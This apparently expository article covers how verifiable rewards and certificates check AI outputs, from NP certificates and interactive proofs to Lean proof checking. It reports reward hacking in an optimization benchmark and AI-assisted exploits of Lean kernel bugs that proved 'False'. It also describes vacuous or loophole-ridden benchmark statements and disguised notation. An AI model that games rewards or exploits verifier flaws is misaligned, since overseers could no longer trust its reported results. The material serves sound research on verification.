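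That restriction also matters for the Hamiltonian paths. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models jointly on 256 environments, the highest difficulty levels reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment. At level 12, a Hamiltonian-path problem has 15 points. A textbook method that builds up paths over subsets of the points needs about 2^15 × 15^2, or 7 million, steps, which takes a laptop well under a second. NP-completeness describes how the work grows for large networks, whereas a 15-point problem is hard for the model mainly because it has to work without a computer.

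The training still helped. Zeng and colleagues started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR on a fixed dataset. Training it for another 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing on the old dataset for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49 points. The variety of environments seems to have mattered more than the number of problems. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, yet accuracy on 50 held-out environments rose as the number of training environments grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 256.

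These comparisons vary the number of environments and the way training sets the difficulty. They don't separate environments that check a witness from those that compute the answer, so they don't show whether certificates contributed anything that answer keys computed on demand would not. Certificates clearly help in building the environments, because nobody has to write a solver. Even so, the team wrote all 400 environments by hand, after finding that leading language models struggled to design tasks in which checking is much easier than solving.

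### Planted solutions

A generator plants a solution when it chooses the solution first and builds the problem around it. Every instance then has a solution, so a rejection always means that the model failed to find one. This avoids a difficulty from the previous section, where a failed proof of a true statement and a bogus proof of a false one had to receive the same reward.

If the generator picks the extra links uniformly, planting also skews the training set toward networks with many solutions. A network with ten Hamiltonian paths is ten times as likely to appear as an equally large one with a single path, because any of the ten could have been the planted one. A more fundamental concern is that the promise of a solution might make the search easier.

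Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) studied that suspicion as a game in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* A challenger picks an instance and a solver looks for a witness, both with limited computing time. In the original version, the solver also wins if no witness exists, so the challenger may be unable to tell who won. They asked whether, if some challenger can stump solvers in this game, another can do so while picking only solvable instances.

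A challenger has two natural ways to be sure that an instance is solvable. It can generate the instance together with a witness, as RLVE does. This can produce hard instances exactly when one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, with the product as the instance and the primes as the planted witness. Alternatively, the challenger can choose a type of problem whose instances all have solutions. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that if some problem in NP is hard on average, in a suitably strong sense, then at least one of these two ways yields instances that are hard to solve even though a solution is guaranteed to exist.

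The theorem shows that some hard generator exists, but not that any particular generator is hard. In *Finding hidden hamiltonian cycles*, Broder, Frieze and Shamir studied networks of n points in which a Hamiltonian cycle (a Hamiltonian path that returns to its start) is hidden among a number of random links proportional to n. Their algorithm finds a Hamiltonian cycle in about n³ log n steps, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. RLVE's links have directions, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it shows that a planted instance of an NP-complete problem can be easy.

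How hard a planted solution is to find depends heavily on the type of object planted. According to *Finding Planted Cycles in a Random Graph* (2025), a polynomial-time algorithm can recover almost all of a planted collection of cycles whenever the network contains enough information to identify them. Planted cliques, which are groups of points that all link to one another, are easy to find when they are large enough. But researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique whose size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of points, even when the network contains enough information to identify it. A trainer who wants problems that stay hard at large sizes therefore has to consider what the generator plants, because the NP-completeness of the general problem doesn't establish that the generated instances are hard.

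### A valid solution is not necessarily the best

A tour of length 100 through 50 cities certifies that a tour of that length exists, but not that it is the shortest. Complexity theorists place the traveling salesman problem in NP by asking whether there is a tour of length at most L. A tour within that limit proves that the answer is yes. Proving that 100 is the minimum also requires showing that the answer is no for every L below 100, and the tour is no evidence for that.

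Trainers who lack this evidence can compare the model's solution with one from a conventional program. In *NP-ENGINE*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) built ten optimization tasks in five domains: clustering in networks, scheduling, splitting networks into balanced parts, selecting subsets and planning paths. Each task has a generator, a checker and a heuristic solver, which is a fast program that usually finds good solutions but can't guarantee they are the best. For the traveling salesman problem, the solver repeatedly builds a tour by going to the nearest unvisited city and then improves it through small changes.

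The reward is the sum of a format score and a solution score. The format score is 1 if the output is correctly formatted and −1 if it is not. The solution score is −1.5 if the solution is invalid, and otherwise it is the solution's quality ratio. For a tour, this ratio is the length of the solver's tour divided by the length of the model's, so a tour twice as long as the solver's scores 0.5.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, on this reward, moving from easy to hard problems. Largely the same group reported identical main scores in *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), so the two papers amount to one experiment. The follow-up adds comparisons with other training methods. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions on 1,000 test problems, the average quality ratio in percent (counting invalid solutions as zero), and the average score on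 five unrelated benchmarks of mathematics, logic, science and instruction-following.

| Training | Valid solutions | Quality | Unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 29.6 | 14.6 | 50.4 |
| Imitation of a larger model's solutions | 56.8 | 43.0 | 38.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed reward for any valid solution | 86.6 | 17.8 | 51.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward based on the quality ratio | 93.1 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

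With the fixed reward, the model learned to produce valid solutions but learned almost nothing about producing good ones. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking, since a valid solution is often easy to find. The checker was sound, since every solution it accepted met the constraints. The gap was in the specification, because the researchers wanted short tours but rewarded any valid tour.

Even with the better reward, the solutions were often poor. On path planning, valid solutions rose from 3.5 to 98.2 percent, but quality reached only 28.9 percent. A tour with a ratio of 0.29 is about 3.4 times as long as the solver's. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model from 2025, produced slightly fewer valid solutions overall (91.5 percent) but scored 76.9 percent on quality. The imitating model also did better than the reinforcement-trained one among valid solutions, with an average ratio (quality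 divided by validity) of 0.76 against 0.50, though it may have solved mainly the easier problems. The imitating model's large losses on unrelated benchmarks are a stronger argument for reinforcement learning.

A reference solver serves as an answer key for quality, and it can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe the ratio as never exceeding 1, which holds only if no model beats the solver. Their scores show that Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they tested without training, did so in scheduling. It produced valid solutions 97.0 percent of the time and had an average quality of 97.5 percent, so its valid schedules were on average slightly better than the solver's. A model can also earn full marks for a mediocre solution if the solver's is no better.

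### Ranking solutions against each other

Trainers can also do without a reference, so nobody needs to know the best possible score. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, used 12 tasks from AtCoder Heuristic Contests, in which contestants write programs that look for good solutions to optimization problems. The model writes 16 programs for a task, and each runs on the same 10 hidden instances. On each instance, a program that crashes, runs out of time or returns an invalid solution gets −1. The best valid program gets 1, and the other valid ones get from 0.5 for second place down to −0.5 for the lowest places. Programs that tie for first place share the average of the ranks they occupy, so each gets at most 0.5. The training algorithm uses each program's average over the 10 instances to determine how strongly to reinforce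 it.

Ranks avoid two problems with raw scores. If scores differ by thousands of points on one instance and by tens on another, the first instance dominates the average, even when the second distinguishes good programs from bad ones more reliably. The second problem is that the model often writes many variants of one ordinary method and only one program with a better idea. The modest rewards for the variants can then together influence training more than the reward for the best program. Giving the best program a clear margin over second place reduces this effect.

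This method raised the contest rating of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 845 to 987, still below about three-quarters of human contestants. It also improved the model's results by an average of 2.4 percentage points on three sets of ordinary programming problems with exact answers, none of which were in its training. Training on raw scores raised the rating to 903 and left results on the three sets almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues conclude that gains from training on raw scores don't transfer to exact problems, but the results for their second model, GLM-Z1-9B-0414, support this less well. Training on raw scores raised its result on one of the three sets from 49.2 to 53.3 percent, close to the 54.7 percent it reached with ranks.

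A rank doesn't measure absolute quality, because the best of 16 bad programs still gets 1. The environment can certify that each solution is valid and how well it scores. This is enough for steady improvement, as it is in the search for mathematical constructions.

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that builds on its best-scoring proposals, applies the same idea without retraining a model. In 2025 it improved a record for the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The record in 11 dimensions was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. If the spheres have radius 1, a checker has to confirm that each outer center is at distance 2 from the central one and that every two outer centers are at least 2 apart. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs quickly, but the arithmetic must be exact because rounding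 could hide a small overlap. The arrangement proves that 593 spheres fit but doesn't settle whether 594 do, and the best proved upper limit at the time was 868.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to many problems of this type, where the goal is to find an object with good numerical properties. Setting up a problem typically took them a few hours at most. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts 67 problems in that project. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several.

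### Why "no solution exists" is harder to certify

The upper limit on the kissing number and the claim that no tour is shorter than 100 both mean that something doesn't exist. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to co-NP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". The definition of co-NP doesn't guarantee such a certificate when the answer is "yes".

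Every problem in co-NP translates into unsatisfiability in polynomial time. So if every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that a program could check quickly, every problem in co-NP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. If P equals NP, the two classes are equal, because a fast method for deciding satisfiability also decides unsatisfiability.

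Proofs of unsatisfiability do exist, and machines can check them. Take four clauses:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

The first two clauses imply x, because whichever value y has, one of them is true only if x is true. The last two imply "not x" in the same way. These conclusions contradict each other, so no assignment works. Each step uses a rule called resolution, which takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, and combines them into a new clause without that variable. A checker goes through the steps one at a time.

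A proof that no solution exists can be very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether one can color the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. For the numbers up to 7,824 it is possible, and the coloring is a certificate of 7,824 bits, less than a kilobyte. For the numbers up to 7,825 it is impossible, and the proof their software produced took up about 200 terabytes. Adding one number to the problem made the evidence some 200 billion times as long. The proof is as sound as the coloring, but it doesn't meet the requirement that a certificate be short.

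A statement that needs a long proof in one system may have a short proof in another. For example, 101 pigeons obviously don't fit into 100 holes with one pigeon per hole. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that when this claim is written as a formula, the number of steps needed to prove it by resolution alone grows exponentially with the number of holes. With stronger rules that allow a proof to introduce new variables, the growth is only polynomial. Nobody has found a set of rules that gives short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, and none exists if NP and co-NP differ.

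A model trained only on problems with planted solutions is never rewarded for recognizing an impossible problem. A trainer could add impossible problems by planting a contradiction in each and storing the label "unsatisfiable" as the answer key. But if half of the problems were impossible and the model had to output only the label, guessing would succeed half the time. Requiring a checkable proof would prevent this, but only for problems whose proofs are short enough for the model to write.

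### Negative claims with short certificates

For some problems, short evidence that nothing better exists is always available. Linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum under linear limits, is the most useful example. Suppose a bakery earns $5 on each loaf and $4 on each cake. Both need 1 kilogram of flour, and the bakery has 5. A loaf takes 2 hours of oven time and a cake 1, with 8 hours available. Baking x loaves and y cakes therefore requires

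x + y ≤ 5 and 2x + y ≤ 8

Three loaves and two cakes satisfy both limits and earn $23. Adding three times the flour limit to the oven limit shows that no plan earns more. The left sides add up to 5x + 4y, which is the profit, and the right sides add up to 15 + 8, or 23. The multipliers 3 and 1 are called a dual solution. Whenever a linear program has a best solution, multipliers exist that prove it is the best, so the plan and the multipliers form a short certificate of optimality.

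The guarantee no longer holds when the answers must be whole numbers, as in most scheduling and routing problems. Suppose ten points are all linked to one another, and the task is to choose as many points as possible without choosing two that are linked. The answer is one, but if the only limits are that each linked pair contributes at most 1, the best multipliers prove an upper bound of five, because choosing half of every point satisfies all the limits. Solvers close such gaps by splitting the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

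Even an imperfect bound is useful. If a tour has length 100 and a proof shows that no tour is shorter than 97, the tour is at most about 3 percent longer than the shortest possible one. A training reward equal to the proved bound divided by the tour's length could underrate a tour but never overrate it, whereas a reward based on a heuristic solver can do either.

The claim that a number is prime is also a claim that something doesn't exist, in this case a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. For 229, it consists of the number 6 and the factorization 228 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 19. The checker confirms that 6^228 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 229, and that dividing the exponent by 2, 3 or 19 gives other remainders (228, 134 and 165). The powers of 6 must then run through 228 different remainders before they repeat, which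 is possible only if 229 is prime.

This check works only if the listed factors are themselves prime, so a verifier that doesn't confirm this is easy to fool. For example, a dishonest producer could claim that 85, which is 5 × 17, is prime by offering the number 4 and the factorization 84 = 6 × 14. The arithmetic passes, because dividing 4^84 by 85 leaves a remainder of 1, while 4^14 and 4^6 both leave 16, but 6 and 14 are not prime. Pratt's certificate therefore includes a certificate for each factor, for the factors used in those certificates, and so on down to 2. The total length still grows only with about the square of the number of digits.

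### Proof by questioning

When no short certificate is available, the checker can ask questions, most simply by testing a random part of the claim. This saves work only if an error shows up in many places. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference schedule with J requirements, where checking one requirement at random detects a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. If J is 200 and the schedule violates a single requirement, it takes about 600 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding the violation, while checking every requirement once takes only 200.

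Interactive proofs can arrange this with algebra. They represent true as 1 and false as 0 and turn a formula into a polynomial. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "and" becomes multiplication, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Adding up the polynomial's values over all assignments counts the satisfying ones, so a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0. The polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the checker uses those values to detect false claims.

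Take the formula "x or y", and suppose the producer, usually called the prover, correctly claims that it has three satisfying assignments. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up the polynomial over both values of y and sends the result, x + 1. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's result gives 5 + 1 = 6, so the prover must now show that the polynomial with x = 5 adds up to 6.
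3. The prover sends 5 + y − 5y, or 5 − 4y. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's last expression gives 5 − 28 = −23. The checker computes the original polynomial at x = 5 and y = 7, which is 5 + 7 − 35, also −23, and accepts.

A prover that falsely claimed two satisfying assignments would have to send a different first expression, such as 2x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. But 2x equals the true expression x + 1 only at x = 1. Unless the checker picks 1, the prover must support another false claim, and the checker tests the last claim by computing the polynomial itself. In practice, all the arithmetic uses remainders modulo a large prime p. For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the chance that a false claim passes is at most 100 × 400 / p, which is less than one in 10^25 when p is above 2^100.

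The checker still runs in polynomial time, but the honest prover may need to add exponentially many terms. Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs of this kind are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games.

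In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) built the idea into a model checker, a tool that determines whether the formal description of a system has a stated property. It solves the problem first and then answers random questions about a record of its main steps. In tests that allowed the tool up to 15 minutes, checking its answers never took more than 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in 4 million. But the tool took on average almost six times as long as NuSMV, an established model checker.

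### Self-proving models

The provers in these protocols are conventional programs. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, asked whether a neural network could learn to act as the prover. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed checker that the answer is correct.

The guarantee is stronger for the checker than for the model. According to course slides from MIT, an honest prover can always convince the checker of a correct answer, and for any input and any wrong answer, every prover fails to convince it except with a small probability δ. This second condition holds for every input and makes no assumption about the model. The model only has to produce a correct answer and a convincing proof with high probability on inputs drawn from a given distribution. A user can therefore rely on an accepted answer even for an unusual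 input, but the model may fail to prove its answers on such inputs more often than its average suggests. The title of the version published in 2025, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, refers to this combination.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded exchanges in which the checker accepted an honest prover's proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own exchanges and learns from those that the checker accepts. The second method is RLVR without reference answers, since the checker needs only the input, the answer and the proof.

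Amit and colleagues report training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. The proof needs only two extra numbers. For 84 and 60, the model could answer 12 and supply 3 and −4 as proof. The checker confirms that 12 divides both inputs and that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. Any common divisor of 84 and 60 must divide the left side of this equation, so it also divides 12 and cannot be larger than 12. According to a summary by Papernotes, the model proved its answers 96 percent of the time when it had learned from annotated transcripts.

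The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs along with answers, but the problem didn't need them. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, so a user could compute the answer instead of checking it. The proof was also an ordinary short certificate, and the harder protocols for problems beyond NP would require far more computation from the model. As *Neural Interactive Proofs* points out, self-proving models also depend on a hand-designed checker and proof system. Before training starts, people must formally define a correct answer and find a sound protocol for it. Transcript learning also requires an honest prover, which usually means a program for solving the problem already exists.

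## Mathematical proofs in Lean

Self-proving models usually need a hand-designed checker for each new kind of problem. In mathematics, the proof-checking language Lean can serve as the checker for nearly every theorem. As Computational Complexity recounts, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct. Mathematicians later built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

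Human referees had already struggled with very long proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than a grocer stacks oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. After four years of review, a panel of twelve referees said it was only "99 percent" sure the proof was correct. Hales then began a project to check the whole proof by computer, using software older than Lean, and finished it in 2014.

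### What the kernel checks

The following theorem is a variant of an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) :
    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q. The second is the statement that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The third is the proof.

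In Lean, a proof is a piece of data, and the statement it proves is its type, much as "whole number" is the type of 7. A proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The third line is such a function, which takes a pair h and returns its two parts in the opposite order.

A small program, the kernel, works out the type of the proof, starting with its innermost parts. Since h proves "p and q", h.right proves q and h.left proves p. The new pair therefore proves "q and p", and the whole function proves "if p and q, then q and p". This matches the second line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the third line returned the parts in their original order, the function would prove only "if p and q, then p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

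For long proofs, authors instead use tactics, which are programs that construct the proof for them. The whole proof of this theorem can be the single word "grind", which is the name of one tactic. According to Lean's reference manual, every tactic has to produce a proof that the kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. Certifying algorithms divide the work in the same way, with a small checker examining the output of a large untrusted program. Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture, that this design suits AI because the kernel can check a proof without trusting whatever wrote it.

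### Proofs of limited length

Finding proofs becomes a problem in NP once the question limits their length. An instance consists of a statement and a number n, and the answer is "yes" if the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The proof is the certificate. Certificates must be short relative to the instance, so complexity theorists write n in unary, as a row of n ones, which makes the instance at least as long as any proof it allows. In decimal, a limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits, while the proof could be a million symbols long.

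With n in unary, the problem is NP-complete for any standard proof system whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into the statement "some choice of true and false makes every clause true". If a satisfying assignment exists, a proof can consist of that assignment and a check of each clause. The length of such a proof stays below a fixed power of the formula's length, and that bound can serve as n. Otherwise, the statement is false, and a sound system has no proof of it at any length.

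In Lean, the limit n has to cover the kernel's steps as well as the symbols in the proof, because a short proof can require a long calculation. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0, a compact proof could make earlier kernels compute a number many gigabytes long, and the new version stops at 128 megabytes.

Kurt Gödel raised a forerunner of this problem in a letter to John von Neumann in March 1956, fifteen years before Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete. Gödel imagined a machine that decides whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of length n, and asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n on the best possible machine. He could show that it grows at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They would only have to choose n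 large enough that, if the machine found no proof, there was no reason to think further about the problem. In today's terms, a machine that fast would prove that P equals NP.

Choosing a large enough n is difficult because no program can take any statement and calculate a length limit that is sure to allow a proof if the statement is provable. With such a program, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by testing every string of symbols up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this. Gödel had already shown that any consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof of any length.

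A short statement can need an enormous proof. Logicians can construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof of fewer than a billion symbols". If it had such a proof, the system would have proved a falsehood. In a sound system, the sentence is therefore true, and it has a longer proof, which lists every string of fewer than a billion symbols and shows that none of them proves it. So not every true mathematical statement has a short certificate. The kernel's completeness is relative to a chosen proof length, and a failed search up to that length does not rule out a longer proof.

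### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

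The announcement was a four-page note. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof" were correct (quoted in Mint, 2026). Xataka organizes the checks under four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the release as a test for any proof "verified in Lean".

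Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge didn't write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier. In Mathlib's definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns an arbitrary value at 1, and the exception keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

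The files must also compile, meaning that Lean can process all of them without errors. Dozens of people rebuilt the library, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a separate rebuild on a machine without a network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof.

A library can compile and still prove the wrong statement, so Buzzard also asks whether it proves exactly the intended one. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems match the statements they are meant to prove. Sutherland found that these theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats propositions that imply each other as equal, the second allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and the third lets Lean treat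 related objects as the same object. Checking the axioms matters because Lean lets an author assume anything as an axiom, including the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, it shows up as an extra axiom.

Finally, to check whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean, the communities relied on programs that check proofs independently of Lean's kernel. HeadTopics reports that nanoda, a checker written in Rust, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and that another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third program, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files after Sutherland raised the step limit for five of them. Lean's official kernel had accepted every file individually by November 22, but its second pass over the complete export was still running.

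Alpöge's serious work on the problem began on October 6 and reached the generalized hypothesis on November 16. Six weeks of search thus produced a proof that a program could check in under half an hour. This is an unusually large example of the asymmetry between finding and checking that the definition of NP allows for. The comparison is rough, since nanoda ran on 80 threads, using as much as 37 hours of processor time, and the search drew on a century and a half of mathematics as well as Alpöge's guidance. It also does not bear on whether P equals NP, because a faster method of finding such proofs may exist.

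On November 25 a proof of 76,000 lines appeared, about 230 times shorter than the first, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed it by computer. The length of the first proof was therefore a large overestimate of how much evidence the hypothesis needs. An accepted proof sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof, just as a valid tour sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest tour.

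None of these checks requires anyone to understand the argument. Alpöge wrote of presenting a complete proof before mastering the mathematics around it, and ENTER.CO reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt said no human understood it yet. Mathematicians had seen a milder case before. Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem about which some doubts remained, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so. According to slides from Lean's developers (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

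### Bugs in the checker

In the definition of NP, soundness is a property of an exact procedure V, but the Lean kernel is a program that people wrote, and it can contain mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses this worry by noting that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This protects well against accidents, but events in the summer of 2026 showed that it is weaker against a producer who deliberately looks for bugs.

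On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported the error.

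Nanoda did not have this bug. But according to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2, a single proof can exploit one bug in the official kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda, and Kumar had demonstrated this with a nanoda bug that its maintainers had only just fixed. An honest author would have to trigger both bugs in the same proof by accident, while a dishonest author needs only to know of one bug in each checker and combine them.

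In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported three more ways to prove "False", and Lean 4.34.0 fixed all three. Nanoda accepted the false proof from one of them. Another exploited the 32-bit counter that Lean uses to track how many parts of a running program refer to an object, rather than a flaw in a logical rule. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built proof could make the counter overflow and corrupt the object. All three bugs required deliberately constructed input, so ordinary users were at little risk, but anyone checking the output of a capable AI model has to consider such input.

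*Lean4Lean* (2024), which introduced the lean4lean checker, lists three defenses against such bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. It argues that testing helps least, because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. Reimplementation helps to the extent that the checkers fail on different inputs. In a guide to such checkers, ammkrn compares them to the circles of a Venn diagram, in which the user trusts only that no error lies where all the circles overlap.

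Formally verifying the checker gives the strongest protection. Mint reports that con-leche and con-ron, another program that checked the Riemann proof, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These guarantees still rest on some assumptions, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, but they leave much less room for the kind of exploit Kumar found. A trick in the Riemann proof would have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two verified checkers, and then still work in a version a fraction of the length. Sutherland put the chance of anything strange at approximately zero.

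### When the formal statement is not the intended one

A perfect kernel would still certify only the formal statement. A specification gap between that statement and what people meant can come from a very small difference in the text. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 evaluates to 0. The schoolbook identity (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, because (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, and it can't be proved even though it looks obvious.

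Other translation errors make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose a problem concerns a number x strictly between 0 and 1, but the translator declares x to be a whole number. No such whole number exists, so the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows. Logicians call such a statement vacuous, and a model can "solve" it in one line, whatever the original problem was.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audited benchmarks of Lean statements used to test AI provers. The audit used programs that search for suspicious patterns and prompts that ask a language model whether a statement means what it should. It produced 4,833 findings in five benchmarks, of which 398 were mechanically proven, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards by Gupta and Joshi (2026). The findings included vacuous statements and loopholes in the test software,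 which raise a model's score, and unprovable statements, which lower it.

The 398 proven findings are about 8 percent of the total. The rest are unproven warnings, some of which are probably harmless. The total also can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many statements the benchmarks contain and how many findings concern the same statement. But the 398 machine-proven faults show that a score on these benchmarks is not a reliable measure of how many intended problems a model can solve, even if the kernel checks every proof correctly.

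The gap also affects research results. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for a proof that the theory exists and has a further property, the mass gap. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile commentary, argues that the code proves only "weak existence", meaning that a sequence of approximations has a limit, without establishing the properties that the limit should have. The official description of the prize problem excludes this as a solution to the existence part unless other arguments supply those properties. If the commentary is right, the announcement can be misleading even if the Lean proof has no errors. Settling the question takes someone who knows the physics,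 because running the kernel again would only recheck the proof.

Researchers found a different mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September the company released a paper with a solution to the prize problem about these equations, together with a formal version in Lean. On October 6 a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean version doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

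OpenAI's explanation is compatible with Hansen's finding, and the theorem is still proved on either account. But the mismatch means that Lean's check no longer supports the written argument. If the two proofs differ, an error on page 40 of the paper could have no counterpart in the code, so the kernel would not detect it. This matters most to mathematicians who read the paper to learn the method and use it elsewhere. At a meeting in London that month, Buzzard said that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

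### Fixing the statement before seeing the proof

People ordinarily use Lean on the assumption that authors make mistakes but don't cheat. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends stricter checks for them. A Lean file can run programs and change notation while the computer processes it, so an author could redefine a symbol to make a theorem look right on the screen but mean something trivial. In May 2025, after a bug had affected proofs by one of DeepSeek's models, Rute (2025) called for a checker that people could reasonably trust to handle AI-generated proofs, proof bounties and gigantic libraries.

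Lean's developers started work on such a tool, Comparator, the following month. The user first writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement with "sorry" in place of a proof. The AI model or other producer supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a real proof. According to leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), the tool then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which prevents them from altering the rest of the computer.
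2. It exports the results as plain data that can no longer run any code.
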